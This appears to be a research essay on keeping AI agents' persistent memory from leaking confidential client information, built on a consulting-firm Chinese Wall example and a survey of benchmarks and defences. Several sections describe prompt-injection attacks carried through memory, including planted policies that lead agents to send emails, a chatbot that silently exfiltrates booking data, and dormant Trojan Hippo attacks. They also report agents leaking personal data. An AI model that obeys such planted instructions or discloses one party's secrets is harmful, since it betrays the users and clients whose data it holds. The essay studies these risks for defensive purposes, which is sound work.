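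Without defences, this happened in 88.6% of runs across nine open models. It never happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5, in 100 runs each. Leong screened 18 models and chose the nine from 11 that failed a preliminary test, so the 88.6% is higher than the risk for open models in general. The study also used only one scenario, in which the user asked the agent to save any policies it found.

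For the last session, Leong then removed the agent's tool for reading stored facts. The attack failed every time for eight of the nine models, which is good evidence that memory had carried the instruction. The ninth model had refused to send the email when it read the policy from memory. Without the tool, it found the original document again and obeyed it in all 40 runs.

Unit 42 demonstrated a similar attack on a travel-booking chatbot it had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. A web page influenced the summary at the end of one session. Days later, the chatbot booked a trip as asked and silently sent the booking details to an outside server. This was a single demonstration with Amazon's optional protections switched off, and Amazon says switching them on prevents the attack.

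The repair condition also applies to planted instructions if the record lists untrusted sources as well as companies. A session that can load a note based on a web page then starts as untrusted, and a Fides-style policy can block a consequential action. Meta's Rule of Two would also count the session as processing untrustworthy input. Both safeguards still depend on correct labels, and the false policy in Leong's test came from the organisation's own document collection, which many firms would label as trusted.

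### Disclosure to the wrong person

*GateMem* (2026) tested whether agents with shared memory give information to people who should not have it. Its 91 invented episodes are set in medical care, offices, education and households. In each, people with different access rights talk to one assistant, which is given the access policy and the identity of whoever is asking. In the office episodes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 violated the policy in 16% to 34% of the access tests, depending on the memory design. A violation means the assistant revealed protected information or failed to refuse or redact its answer, so actual disclosure may have been less frequent.

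With Mem0, GPT-5.4 had the lowest violation rate, 16%, but it properly answered only 40% of legitimate questions. With the full history in its context, it answered 90% of them properly but had a 34% violation rate. Some of the difference in violations may therefore be because the model with Mem0 lacked the restricted information, not because it withheld it.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) studies secrets that appear in no single session but emerge when an agent combines records from several. Its comparisons suggest that memory systems disclose less partly because their searches miss some relevant records, so a better search could make the same agent leak more. Removing the shared details that link records reduced disclosure in several systems.

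At the advisory firm, one note might record that Oil Company A expects to close a purchase in June, and another that Bank A is arranging a loan for a gas field. Together the notes reveal the bid, though neither does alone. A summary based on both notes must list both companies among its sources.

Jarin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of disclosure by a commercial product. They filled Gemini's memory with details about fictional users, then gave it tasks that involved sending emails. They counted a detail as leaked only if it reached the recipient and had not appeared in the current session. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 kinds of detail leaked at least once, including home addresses, health information and immigration status. The researchers ran this test only on Gemini because the other four assistants did not send emails on their own.

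The researchers designed their prompts to test whether such leaks were possible, so 31.9% is not an estimate for everyday use. The leaked details belonged to the user for whom Gemini was writing, so the experiment shows that remembered information can reach an outsider, but not that one client's secrets can reach another client. A rule that checked only the current session would have given no reason to block those emails, because the details had entered Gemini's memory in earlier conversations.

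## Should an agent keep one permanent record or a separate memory for each client?

The advisory firm has two simple ways to stop Monday's note from reaching Thursday's session. It could keep the agent's access record permanently, so that the agent's history carries over into every session along with its notes. Or it could split the agent's memory by client, so that a session for Oil Company B cannot load anything from Oil Company A. Both options ensure that the record at the start of a session covers the sources of the agent's memory, because either the record lasts as long as the memory or the memory is small enough for a short record to cover.

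### The cost of never resetting the record

Suppose the firm has grown to nine clients: three oil companies, three banks and three car makers, with competition only within each group. An agent with a permanent record can read only one company's files in each group, so it can't ever read the files of more than three clients.

If each request to a class is equally likely to concern any of its m companies, the system refuses, on average, a fraction (m−1)/m of requests after the first. The first request always succeeds and limits the agent to that company, and each later request has a 1/m chance of concerning the same company. The refusal rate for later requests is two-thirds for a class of three oil companies and 90% for a class of ten. With three companies, the system refuses an average of six of the first ten requests.

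The firm can avoid most refusals by sending each request to an agent that has already read the right client's files. It needs at least three agents by Brewer and Nash's staffing theorem, and three are enough if no two choose the same company in any class. If each agent chooses its first company in each class at random, the three agents cover all three oil companies with probability 3!/3³, or about 22%, and all nine clients about 1% of the time. The firm therefore has to assign clients to agents in advance. Its memory is then divided by client even though each agent keeps a permanent record, because each agent remembers only one oil company, one bank and one car maker.

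In such a pool, an agent that accidentally opens one of Oil Company B's files can never work for Oil Company A again, and replacing it means losing whatever it had learned about its other clients.

A permanent record causes a worse problem under the write rule. Sandhu pointed out that a subject that has read two companies' files cannot write at all. An agent whose record resets can write again at the start of the next session, but an agent with a permanent record never can. Once it has read both Oil Company A's and Bank A's files, it can't save another note about either company, so its persistent memory stops growing.

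### Why labels that only rise end up everywhere

The firm could let the agent save notes that carry the names of all the companies it has read about, as Sharifi's method does. The agent can then write again, but restrictions spread from each session to its notes and from those notes to later sessions.

Under Clark Weissman's original high-water mark rule, from 1969, opening a file raised its label to the highest level of any file the user had open, so someone who checked a spelling while writing a secret report needlessly made the dictionary secret.

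A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a fraction p of the items in a shared memory carry Oil Company A's name, and each session loads k items at random. The chance that a session picks up the name is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 10% of stored items carry one client's name and each session loads five items at random, 41% of sessions pick up the name, and so do all the notes they save. If the notes from all these sessions replaced the store, 41% of items would carry the name, and 93% of the next sessions would pick it up. Real searches mostly return notes about the client being served, which slows the spread. But every session loads general notes, such as the firm's house style or its calendar. Once an agent working for Oil Company A has updated the house style, no session for Oil Company B can load it.

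Sandhu's lattice avoids this because the labels on objects and sessions stay fixed and only the user's label rises.

### A memory for each client

The second repair applies Sandhu's principals to memory. In Sandhu's example, Jane Doe works on two projects, Red and Blue, and has three principals: JDoe.Red, JDoe.Blue, and JDoe for her personal files. Each time she logs in, she picks the one for the work she plans to do.

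The firm's agent can work the same way. On Monday it runs as the Oil Company A principal, labelled [1, ⊥], and saves the note about the gas field in that client's memory. On Thursday it runs as the Oil Company B principal, labelled [2, ⊥], and doesn't find the note when it lists its memory directory. It bases its offer for the field on Oil Company B's own files.

Keeping a separate memory for each client easily satisfies the condition on starting records. Everything in Oil Company A's memory comes from Oil Company A or from public sources, so a record that names only Oil Company A covers it. The starting label comes from the principal, so the system does not have to reconstruct what earlier sessions read.

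The analysts still need a permanent record, as in Sandhu's model, because the firm cannot make them forget a board paper the way it can withhold a memory from software.

A project for two clients that do not compete, such as Bank A's loan to Oil Company A, can have a joint memory labelled [1, 1]. Three classes of three companies give 4³ = 64 possible labels, 54 of which combine two or three clients. The firm should therefore create a joint memory only when a project needs it.

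### Namespaces in a current product

Amazon's AgentCore Memory divides records into namespaces, which work like folders. According to AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory*, a developer can put a gateway in front of the store that checks each request against Cedar policies. A policy can require the namespace in the request to match one named in the caller's signed identity token. As long as the model cannot choose the token, a planted instruction cannot give it access to another client's namespace through the gateway.

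The firm would have to depart from AWS's main pattern, which compares an ID on the request with the identity of the person or agent in the token. If the firm used analysts' identities, that pattern would separate memory by analyst instead of by client. An analyst who serves both Oil Company A and Bank A would have one memory containing both clients' information, and two analysts on the same account could not share notes. To get something like Sandhu's principals, the firm needs a token that identifies the project as well as the person, and a policy that checks the project's namespace.

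Some operations create, update or delete many records at once, and the policy engine cannot check those records individually. The firm can block these batch operations with Amazon's ordinary account permissions, and probably should for its agents.

AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends restricting each principal to the namespaces its task requires. It places unpartitioned memory shared by agents or users at the lowest of five maturity levels. It also warns about access policies that nobody revisits after deployment, which matters to a firm whose analysts move between accounts.

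Claude Code's separate notes directory for each code repository gives programmers a similar division by default, provided that each repository belongs to one client.

Separating memory by client fails if the agent stores information in the wrong client's memory. Jarin and colleagues tested conversations in which a user pastes in text that happens to contain a word such as "remember" and then asks for help with an ordinary task. Copilot stored 25% more personal details than in conversations without such cues, and Claude stored 15% more. Similarly, if an analyst pastes an email about Oil Company B into a session for Oil Company A, the agent could store a note about B in A's memory, and the note's namespace would then give the wrong source.

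### Can one agent keep two clients' secrets apart?

Sandhu trusts a human consultant to serve both Bank A and Oil Company A without mixing their secrets. The same trust lets someone with a top-secret clearance publish unclassified articles. If the firm could trust an agent in this way, it could load every client's notes into one context and tell the agent to use only the current client's notes.

Several benchmarks test something close to this. Most rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which sharing a fact is right or wrong depending on the setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis belongs in a letter to a doctor but not in one to a landlord.

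*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models the memories of ten invented people, with about 147 personal details each. The models then wrote messages for tasks such as applying for a bank loan. GPT-5 judged which details each task needed and which were inappropriate, from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak privacy concerns. The researchers scored only the details on which all three viewpoints agreed.

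The violation score is the share of details that a model wrongly revealed at least once across five attempts at every task. It was 14.8% for GPT-4o, 25.1% for GPT-5, 44.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o's score was low partly because it said less. It included only 44% of the details the tasks needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

These rates are high partly because one slip in any task counts, but a client would count it the same way. GPT-5's violation score was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, with a single attempt at each. If an agent has a probability p of revealing a secret in each task, its chance of doing so at least once in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 1% risk per task becomes 33% over 40 tasks. An agent that serves several clients for years therefore needs a far lower error rate than one that handles a single job.

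*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how memories influence a model's answers as well as whether the model discloses them. The researchers gave 18 models a short list of memories and a question from another part of the user's life, and counted a failure if an irrelevant memory clearly distorted any of three answers. The median failure rate was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. The researchers had searched for questions that made models fail, so the median is weak evidence about everyday use. The range is more informative because all the models faced the same questions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18% of them and used relevant memories properly in 98% of a separate set of questions, so a model can keep irrelevant memories out of its answers and still use relevant ones.

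*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) has the test most similar to the advisory firm, and it also covers much newer models. Its 265 scenarios are set in workplaces where several colleagues share an agent system. Each scenario has a written policy that determines the right decision, so the researchers know which facts should affect it. In one arrangement, a single agent had everyone's information and an instruction to put privacy first. It listed the facts it considered relevant, then made the decision. The researchers checked the list, so they could catch an inappropriate fact even if the final answer never mentioned it.

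Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra listed 19% of the inappropriate facts at least once, Claude Fable 5.1 listed 40%, and Kimi K2.5 listed 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers also broke the result down by type of fact:

| Type of inappropriate fact | Share that GPT-5.6 Sol used |
|---|---|
| Personal facts with no bearing on the task | 0.2% |
| Private details attached to a fact the task needs | 35.7% |
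| Facts that look relevant but should not affect the decision | 42.9% |

This breakdown is the best evidence against giving an agent both oil companies' notes. The model almost never disclosed facts that had nothing to do with its task. But nothing in the agent's memory is more relevant to Oil Company B's offer than a rival's price ceiling for the same gas field, and the only reason to leave it out is the firm's promise. A model has less reason to include Bank A's loan terms in a report about drilling, so Sandhu's pairing of a bank with an oil company is safer for a model too, though it isn't safe when the report concerns financing.

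*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 288 cases of secrets that emerge only when notes are combined. The model was told not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need, but it still stated the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it had the complete history. Keeping a separate memory for each client prevents an agent from combining notes across clients, because those notes never share a context, but the agent can still combine notes about a single client. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that memories can shape a model's routine writing even when the text never mentions them, so an agent's silence about a client doesn't prove that the client's information was kept separate.

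Training can damage a model's discretion, though it might also improve it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones on CIMemories. A firm that relied on the model's judgement would have to retest it after each update.

None of these benchmarks tests human consultants on the same tasks, and people may well be bad at ignoring a number they have seen. Sandhu did not need to measure this, because a firm cannot remove knowledge from a consultant's head. A firm can remove information from an agent's memory, so it has less reason to rely on trusting the agent to ignore it.

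### Sorting notes is weaker than withholding them

One compromise is to load all the notes but sort them under headings. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested this with seven models on PersistBench, grouping memories under headings such as "Health" and "Finance". Their best version lowered the average failure rate on irrelevant memories by 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2%, without harming the use of relevant ones. Sorting is therefore worth doing, but the model still reads all the notes.

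Withholding memories worked better, but it also held back useful ones. When the system loaded only memories that closely resembled the question, failures on irrelevant memories fell to 24.4%, but the models failed to make full use of relevant memories in 71.3% of the questions that needed them, up from 23.3%. This loss comes largely from selecting by similarity, which is a poor guide to which memories a task needs and an even worse guide to which client they belong to. In a session for Oil Company B, a filter by client would withhold Oil Company A's notes and keep everything the agent knows about Oil Company B.

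### What a divided memory loses

Filtering memory by client still removes facts that the agent could legitimately have used. Gupta et al. measured this kind of loss by giving each person in a group of coworkers a separate agent that held only that person's information. The agents had to ask one another for anything else.

| Model | Arrangement | Inappropriate facts used | Needed facts found | Correct decisions |
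|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One agent with everything | 40.3% | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One agent per person | 11.4% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent with everything | 19.3% | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent per person | 11.9% | 69.4% | 41.9% |

Dividing the memory reduced both models' use of inappropriate facts but made GPT-6 Astra's decisions much worse. The advisory firm should expect a smaller drop in decision quality, because many of the benchmark's tasks need facts from several colleagues, whereas a report for Oil Company A mostly needs facts about Oil Company A, which are all in one memory. The agents in the benchmark could also pass on inappropriate facts when asked, which sessions that cannot contact each other are unable to do.

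Giving the separate agents a shared memory in addition to their private ones recovered some of the lost facts. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of needed facts that the agents found rose by 14 to 25 percentage points. But the share of restricted facts that reached someone who should not have them also rose, from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instruction. The agents now leaked facts through the shared memory instead of through their messages. The firm would run the same risk if it added a shared memory to its separate client memories and let agents decide what to put there.

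Without a common notebook, though, the agent cannot carry general lessons from one client to the next. Suppose it learns while working for Oil Company A that the regulator rejects drilling applications that lack a clean-up budget. That lesson would help Oil Company B and harm nobody, but it is stored only in Oil Company A's memory. Brewer and Nash's sanitized dataset is the natural place for it. Someone still has to check each lesson before it goes there, because a client's confidential information can look like a general lesson about gas fields, as in "serious buyers drop out above $2.4 billion." The benchmarks test recall of particular facts, so they don't measure how much an agent loses by relearning such lessons for every client.

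### Which repair suits which firm

A permanent record suits an agent whose memory the firm cannot divide, such as an assistant that builds a single background profile from all of a user's chats. A model fine-tuned on client files is another example, since training mixes all the files into the same weights. A permanent record also suits an agent that serves only one company in each class, because the record then never blocks anything the agent needs. If the agent must also write, the record should follow Sandhu's scheme rather than Brewer and Nash's write rule.

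A separate memory for each client suits a firm like the one in the example, where most tasks involve only one client and the notes are files or records that a namespace can hold. It lets the same software serve any number of competitors, and it relies on the gateway and tokens for protection rather than the model's discretion. The firm should combine it with a permanent record for each analyst.

Neither option suits a team that regularly combines information from several clients, such as one that compares oil companies' costs for an industry report. A permanent record blocks the agent from the other companies' data once it has read the first company's, and separate memories prevent it from comparing the figures in any one session. Such a team needs rules that distinguish between individual notes.

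## Can restrictions attach to memory items instead of the agent?

A team that compares oil companies' costs needs to use some notes more widely than others. A restriction on the agent can't allow this, because it applies to everything the agent remembers. A system could instead restrict each memory item separately, so that a session takes on only the restrictions of the items it loads. The firm's agent could then keep notes on every client, and an afternoon's work for Oil Company A would restrict only the sessions that load notes from it.

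### From writing a note to loading it

The approach has four steps:

1. When the agent saves a note, the system labels it with the companies whose information went into it. The application records these sources, because the model could get them wrong.
2. When the agent makes a new item from stored ones, the system computes the new item's label from theirs by a fixed rule.
3. Before any item enters the context, the system compares the item's label with the session's and leaves the item out if the two conflict.
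4. If the item does enter, the session's label expands to include the item's label. The expanded label then decides which files the session may open and how the system labels its notes.

With these steps in place, the two-session leak fails even though each session still starts with an empty record:

| Step | Session's label after the step | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 reads Oil Company A's board paper | Oil Company A | Allowed |
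| It saves a summary, which the system labels "Oil Company A" | Oil Company A | Allowed |
| Session 2 starts | Empty | Allowed |
| It loads the summary | Oil Company A | Allowed |
| It asks for Oil Company B's drilling plan | Oil Company A | Refused |

If session 2 opens the drilling plan first, its label is "Oil Company B" and the system withholds the summary. If session 2 never needs the summary, it can work for Oil Company B all day, which a permanent record would prevent.

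An agent can still lock itself out of files it needs by loading the wrong note. If it loads a note about Oil Company A in the first minute, it can't open Oil Company B's files for the rest of the session. The firm can avoid this by starting each session with the label of the client it serves, so that searches skip that client's rivals.

Step 3 must also cover every way information can leave the store, including direct lookups, summaries that load automatically and lists of file names. A file name like "oil_a_limit_2.4bn" reveals the secret before anyone opens the file, while one like "gas_valuations" reveals little.

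### Labels that list people

Liu develops this approach for a personal assistant whose memory items each carry an audience. The system takes the audience from the messaging service's own identifiers, such as email addresses or phone numbers. It then admits the following items into a conversation:

Adm(C, t) = {m : Current(m, t), and V(C) ⊆ A for some A in AuthSets(m, t)}.

Here C is one turn of a conversation, t is the time, and V(C) is the set of people and agents present. Current(m, t) is true if all the sources of item m are known and nobody has replaced, revoked or quarantined the item or any of its sources. AuthSets(m, t) contains the item's original audience and any further audiences someone has granted. An item may enter the context only if at least one of these audiences by itself includes everyone present.

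Suppose the firm owns the assistant, and the assistant learned the contents of the board paper in a conversation with Ana, Ben and Carla. It can use that information later with Ben alone, but not with Ben and Dev, because Dev wasn't in that conversation. If its memory were divided by conversation, the assistant couldn't use the information even with Ben, who already knows it.

If the system can't determine who is present, it admits only public items, and it doesn't save a new item if it can't determine who may see it. In a small experiment, Liu gave the system missing, forged or conflicting evidence of identity. A policy that let items through in doubtful cases exposed forbidden items in 11 of 13 opportunities. Three cautious policies exposed none, but they withheld 11 to 27 of the 43 items that the people present were allowed to see.

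The guarantee depends on the messaging services' identifiers, the component that matches them to people, the code that records sources, the stored audiences and grants, and the check itself. If the matching component mistakes Dev for Ben, the system will give Dev the board paper even though it applies the rule correctly. Every route from memory to the model must also use the check. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, the search ranking or the stored text.

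Audience labels alone don't enforce a Chinese Wall. The owner belongs to every audience, so when only the owner is talking to the assistant, notes on both oil companies can enter the same context. The same could happen with an analyst who appears in both companies' audiences, because the formula checks each item separately. The firm would need audience labels to control who sees a note and company labels to control which notes can enter the same session.

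### A summary that draws on two clients

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may see Oil Company A's board paper, while Ben, Carla and Dev may see Bank A's loan file. The agent reads both and writes a paragraph about how the oil company will finance its purchase. Liu allows four treatments of such a derived item:

| Treatment | What happens to the financing paragraph |
|---|---|
| Partition | The system stores two notes, one from each source, and each keeps its source's audience |
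| Intersection | The system stores one note, which only the firm, Ben and Carla may see |
| Declassification | The note keeps that audience, and an authorised person adds another exact audience |
| Suppression | The system does not create the note, or quarantines it, because it cannot account for all the sources |

Partition keeps the most information available, but it works only if the content separates cleanly. A sentence such as "the loan covers the highest bid" depends on both files, so it needs the intersection of their audiences. In eight matched test cases, intersection kept the derived item available every time, while blanket suppression never did. But each new source merged in can shrink the audience, so a summary of a year's work might end up visible only to the owner.

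As a memory item's company label gains companies, its audience shrinks. The paragraph's company label is {Oil Company A, Bank A}, which corresponds to Sandhu's [1, 1]. A session that has opened Oil Company B's files therefore can't load the paragraph. If the system labelled the paragraph by its main subject, it might choose only "Bank A", and that session could then load it.

A summary of both oil companies' files would be labeled SYSHIGH, but the agent normally can't write one because step 3 stops the two sources from entering the same session.

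*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines confidentiality and trust labels much as Fides does, but its rule also covers decisions. Suppose a plan includes the instruction "if the limit is above $2.3 billion, email the broker". The email might contain no secret text, but its arrival reveals something about the limit. SPA therefore adds the condition's label to every action that depends on the condition.

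### Loosening the restriction on one item

Some restrictions have to loosen eventually, and Liu's system loosens them through grants. Each grant applies to one item and one exact group of people, and groups from separate grants don't combine. Suppose the financing paragraph's original audience is the firm, Ben and Carla, and a manager grants it to the firm and Ana. Ana and Ben can each see it when alone with the assistant, but the assistant can't use it when both are present, because neither audience includes both. New items don't inherit grants. If the agent can read a source only because of a grant, the system won't let it store a summary of that source.

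*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to trust. Only what the user types, or confirms at a checkpoint, counts as trusted. Everything else enters memory as untrusted, and the main model receives only a reference to it until someone approves the content.

In one of their examples, a user types in a dentist's details and the agent searches the web for more. A page it finds contains a planted instruction to forward the user's files, and the system stores the page as untrusted. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a relative. The agent finds a matching memory item but receives only a reference to it. The checkpoint then shows a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, the item's exact content and the tool that would use it. The reviewer rejects the content if it is the planted instruction and can approve it if it is the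 phone number.

When a reviewer approves content from an untrusted item, the system creates a new, trusted copy and leaves the original unchanged. Stored items therefore satisfy strong tranquility, meaning their labels never change, which rules out System Z's method of relabeling items to permit access. A reviewer can still approve something harmful, but only by explicitly approving that content.

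PerMIT's approvals are looser than Liu's grants in that they cover a value and a tool, but not the recipient, purpose or time. If an analyst approves "$2.4 billion" for an email to Oil Company A's director, the agent may use the same figure in a later email to anyone whose address the user has typed or approved. This makes sense for PerMIT, which is meant to protect agents from malicious content. An advisory firm also needs to protect clients from each other, so it should record the permitted recipients too.

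Item labels let the team that compares oil companies do its work. In a session for Oil Company A, the agent writes a note on the company's drilling costs, and a reviewer checks the note and releases a sanitized copy. The agent and a reviewer do the same for Oil Company B in another session. The team's own session loads only the released copies, so it never holds both companies' confidential files. The original notes and the rest of each client's memory stay restricted.

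### How precisely can a system trace sources?

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer for agents, modelled on an operating system, and explains the main trade-off in labelling. The simplest rule gives everything from a session the session's combined label. If a session contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a website, every note from it is labelled both secret and untrusted. This rule preserves every restriction, provided the system has a record of everything the agent read in the session, but it blocks far too much. At the advisory firm, a note about public drilling regulations would become off limits to Oil Company B because the agent had read Oil Company A's board paper in the same session.

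AgentKernel labels individual items instead:

1. It divides the conversation into segments with known sources.
2. It extracts possible memory items.
3. It works out which segments support each item.
4. It looks for the least restrictive label that still supports the item, within a set tolerance.
5. If several labels qualify and none is stricter than another, it keeps them all instead of merging them into the worst case.

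The regulations note can now stay public, but the method depends on step 3 attributing each note to the right source. The agent's note about the gas field, "likely to sell for up to $2.4 billion", reads like market commentary. If the system attributes it to a news article from the same session, it may label the note public, which would let a session for Oil Company B load it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write material that blurs the boundaries between sources, and they describe reliable segmentation as an open problem.

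Step 4 could leak confidential information even if the tracing is correct. Suppose the article also estimates a price of $2.4 billion. The article supports the note, so the note might qualify for a public label. But the agent may have saved the figure only because the board paper confirmed it, and a rival would value that confirmation more than another journalist's guess.

AgentKernel has a backstop that limits the files and network addresses each tool can reach. This could prevent the agent from sending a mislabelled note to an unapproved address, but not from using the note in Oil Company B's report. The paper argues for the design but doesn't measure how often tracing fails.

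*MemLineage* replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a source contributed with a weight between 0 and 1. Each entry also has a trust number, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. A new entry c takes the highest number among the earlier entries p whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max{trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ}.

A stored note therefore remains untrusted if a chain of summaries, of any length, connects it to an external entry and every link exceeds the threshold. Each summary inherits the untrusted label from the one before it, even across sessions. The guarantee fails if the system underestimates any link in the only chain back to the external source.

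Weights can shrink over a long chain. In one simulation, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link had 70% of the previous one's weight. The fifth link's weight was 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. By then, the system would lose track of the source with a threshold of 0.3 but not with one of 0.1.

MemLineage also has a risky default of trusting a new entry when no source exceeds the threshold. The paper suggests that a cautious deployment could treat such entries as untrusted and accept more false alarms. The advisory firm should likewise withhold any note whose source it can't establish.

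MemLineage protects its labels with cryptography. The writer of an entry signs it together with its trust level and list of sources, so nobody can alter them without the writer's key. A tamper-evident log records every entry, and deleting an entry adds a marker to the log without erasing the original record. But a signature shows only who wrote an entry. If the agent summarises a malicious page, it signs the summary with its own valid key, so the system also has to track sources.

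I expect whole-session labels to be the better choice for most of the firm's work, provided each session serves one client. Everything in an Oil Company A session then gets Oil Company A's label, which restricts few notes unnecessarily because most of them do concern that client. Item-level tracing is worth the risk mainly for notes the firm wants to share more widely, and a reviewer can check those.

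### What do the tests show?

The systems label different things, and their tests measure different things:

| System | What the label records | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's audience-bound memory | Who may see the item | 10,000 generated histories | No forbidden item in 200,000 contexts |
| MemLineage | How far the system trusts the item's sources | Six banking scenarios with a deliberately vulnerable agent | Successful attacks fell from six to none |
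| SPA | Confidentiality and trust | 97 tasks, each spread over several requests | With labels, attack success fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% |
| PerMIT | Whether the user typed or approved the content | Attacks through memory on four models | No attack succeeded when a model reviewed the content |
| AgentKernel | Confidentiality and trust | No experiment | A security argument only |

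Liu's result of zero forbidden items follows from the design as long as the labels are correct. They are correct in generated histories because they come from the generator's record of who was present. The test therefore shows that the software applies the rule properly, but it doesn't measure whether a firm would label its notes correctly. By comparison, a memory search that ignored audiences put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts.

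The recall results are more informative. Liu took the evidence that a question needed and the people present were allowed to see, and measured how much of it was among the five items the system retrieved. Recall was 97.2% with audience labels, 74.0% with a separate memory for each session, and 67.4% with no audience check. The check improved recall because similar facts about other people no longer took up places in the results. For one type of question, adding eight such facts reduced recall from 97.4% to 61.6% without the check, while recall with the check stayed at 97.4%.

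A simpler design selected the 20 top-ranked items and then removed the forbidden ones. It matched the audience check exactly, but there were never enough competing facts to fill all 20 places. If a store held many rivals' notes about the same gas field, all 20 items could be forbidden, and the design would miss a permitted note ranked 21st.

Liu also predicted that audience checks would reduce answers that gave one person's fact in place of another's, but the results on this were inconclusive. There were seven such errors without the checks and none with them, a difference too small for the planned statistical test to detect.

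In SPA, a planning model writes the complete plan before any tool runs, and it sees descriptions of stored results but not the results themselves. This way of planning reduced attack success to 0.3% without the label checks, so the checks had little left to prevent. When they are on, the system checks labels throughout the plan, and a stored result gets its original label back when the plan retrieves it. The 0.2% success rate measured with the checks on is probably too high, because two of the successes were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan.

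The loss of useful work was much larger. SPA rejected about 45% of its plans in the multi-request tests, mainly because they used untrusted information in an action that required trusted input, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. Confidentiality labels alone might block less of the advisory firm's work, but Girrens and Wang did not test them separately. They also ran all the requests in a task within one session, so the experiment measures reuse between requests but not behavior after a reset. When an earlier request had saved a suitable result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without the label checks and 89.9% with them.

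SPA's descriptions could also leak information. The planner receives records of earlier requests, which could include "find the most Oil Company A will pay for the gas field". A planner working for Oil Company B shouldn't see that request even if the answer is hidden, so the firm would have to label the descriptions as well.

PerMIT's test is closer to the problem of persistent memory because it used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants content that stays dormant until a later session. With an ordinary searchable memory and no defence, the attacks never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 80% of the time against Kimi K2.5. Under PerMIT, no attack succeeded when a model acted as reviewer, and at most 10% succeeded even when the checkpoint approved everything.

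The choice of reviewer affected usefulness more than security in this test. With a reviewer that made no mistakes, PerMIT's combined usefulness score was between 86 and 96 out of 100, depending on the main model. With a small Qwen model as reviewer, the score fell to 50 when Kimi K2.5 was the main model. A reviewer that rejects harmless content leaves the agent unable to use much of what it remembers.

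The evidence for MemLineage is thinner. In a scripted test without real model calls, it stopped all three kinds of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped one. In the six banking scenarios, signatures alone stopped no attacks, but with the agent's normal settings only one of the six attacks succeeded even without a defence. The result shows that source tracking can block an attack that signatures miss, but six scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would in practice.

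### Does summarising sanitize information?

Sanitization should prevent a reader from identifying the company behind the information, whereas a summary should keep the most important information. In Oil Company A's board paper, that is the price ceiling, so a good summary is likely to preserve what the firm must protect.

In SPA and PerMIT, summarising content does not by itself loosen the restrictions on it. In SPA, a model's summary of confidential material is as confidential as the material. In PerMIT, a summary of untrusted content remains untrusted until someone approves it.

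The note about the gas field shows that removing names isn't enough either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives a scientific example. An agent helps a researcher with crystallography experiments and saves the preferred methods and settings in a shared guide. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the guide and reveals the direction of the unpublished research. This can happen even if the guide contains no result that the researcher would have thought to mark as secret.

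Brewer and Nash assumed that adequate sanitization was possible if there was enough data to hide the source. Persistent memory makes this assumption harder to meet, because an agent can compare summaries from different dates. Suppose the firm has four oil clients and releases their average price limit for a certain type of field, $2.1 billion. Oil Company A then joins as the fifth client, and the firm releases a new average of $2.16 billion. If the other limits haven't changed, anyone with both summaries can calculate the newcomer's:

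5 × 2.16 − 4 × 2.1 = 2.4.

Each average covers at least four companies and might look safe alone, but together the averages reveal Oil Company A's limit of $2.4 billion. A reviewer who checks only the latest summary would miss this.

Language models can also make connections that are less mathematical. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, a small model pieced together secrets from records that didn't individually reveal them. That experiment tested an agent's own notes, not summaries that a reviewer had approved for release, and the tests of the labelling systems don't measure what a rival could infer from such summaries. There is good reason not to assume that summarising removes sensitive information, but little evidence on how much rewriting would be enough. Until there is more evidence, a summary should keep its sources' labels unless a reviewer releases it, and the reviewer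 should see earlier releases alongside the new one.

### Why the final answer is too late

A firm could more simply let the agent read everything and then filter its final answers for confidential information. This can stop the agent from quoting a secret to a client, but it would not have stopped the $2.5 billion offer, because that figure appears nowhere in Oil Company A's files.

Liu makes the same point about redaction, which can remove words from an answer but can't undo the model's exposure to them. The agent may also have acted before it answers, for example by searching the web for fields worth $2.4 billion, emailing a broker, or saving another note. If the firm has promised that no agent will see both oil companies' files, it breaks that promise as soon as the second file enters the agent's context, whatever the agent writes afterwards.

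PerMIT's designers proved a stronger property for content that stays hidden from the main model, and a proof-checking program verified the core of the proof. Take two runs with the same user input, random choices and timing, but different untrusted content in memory. Then

DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) ⟹ Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2).

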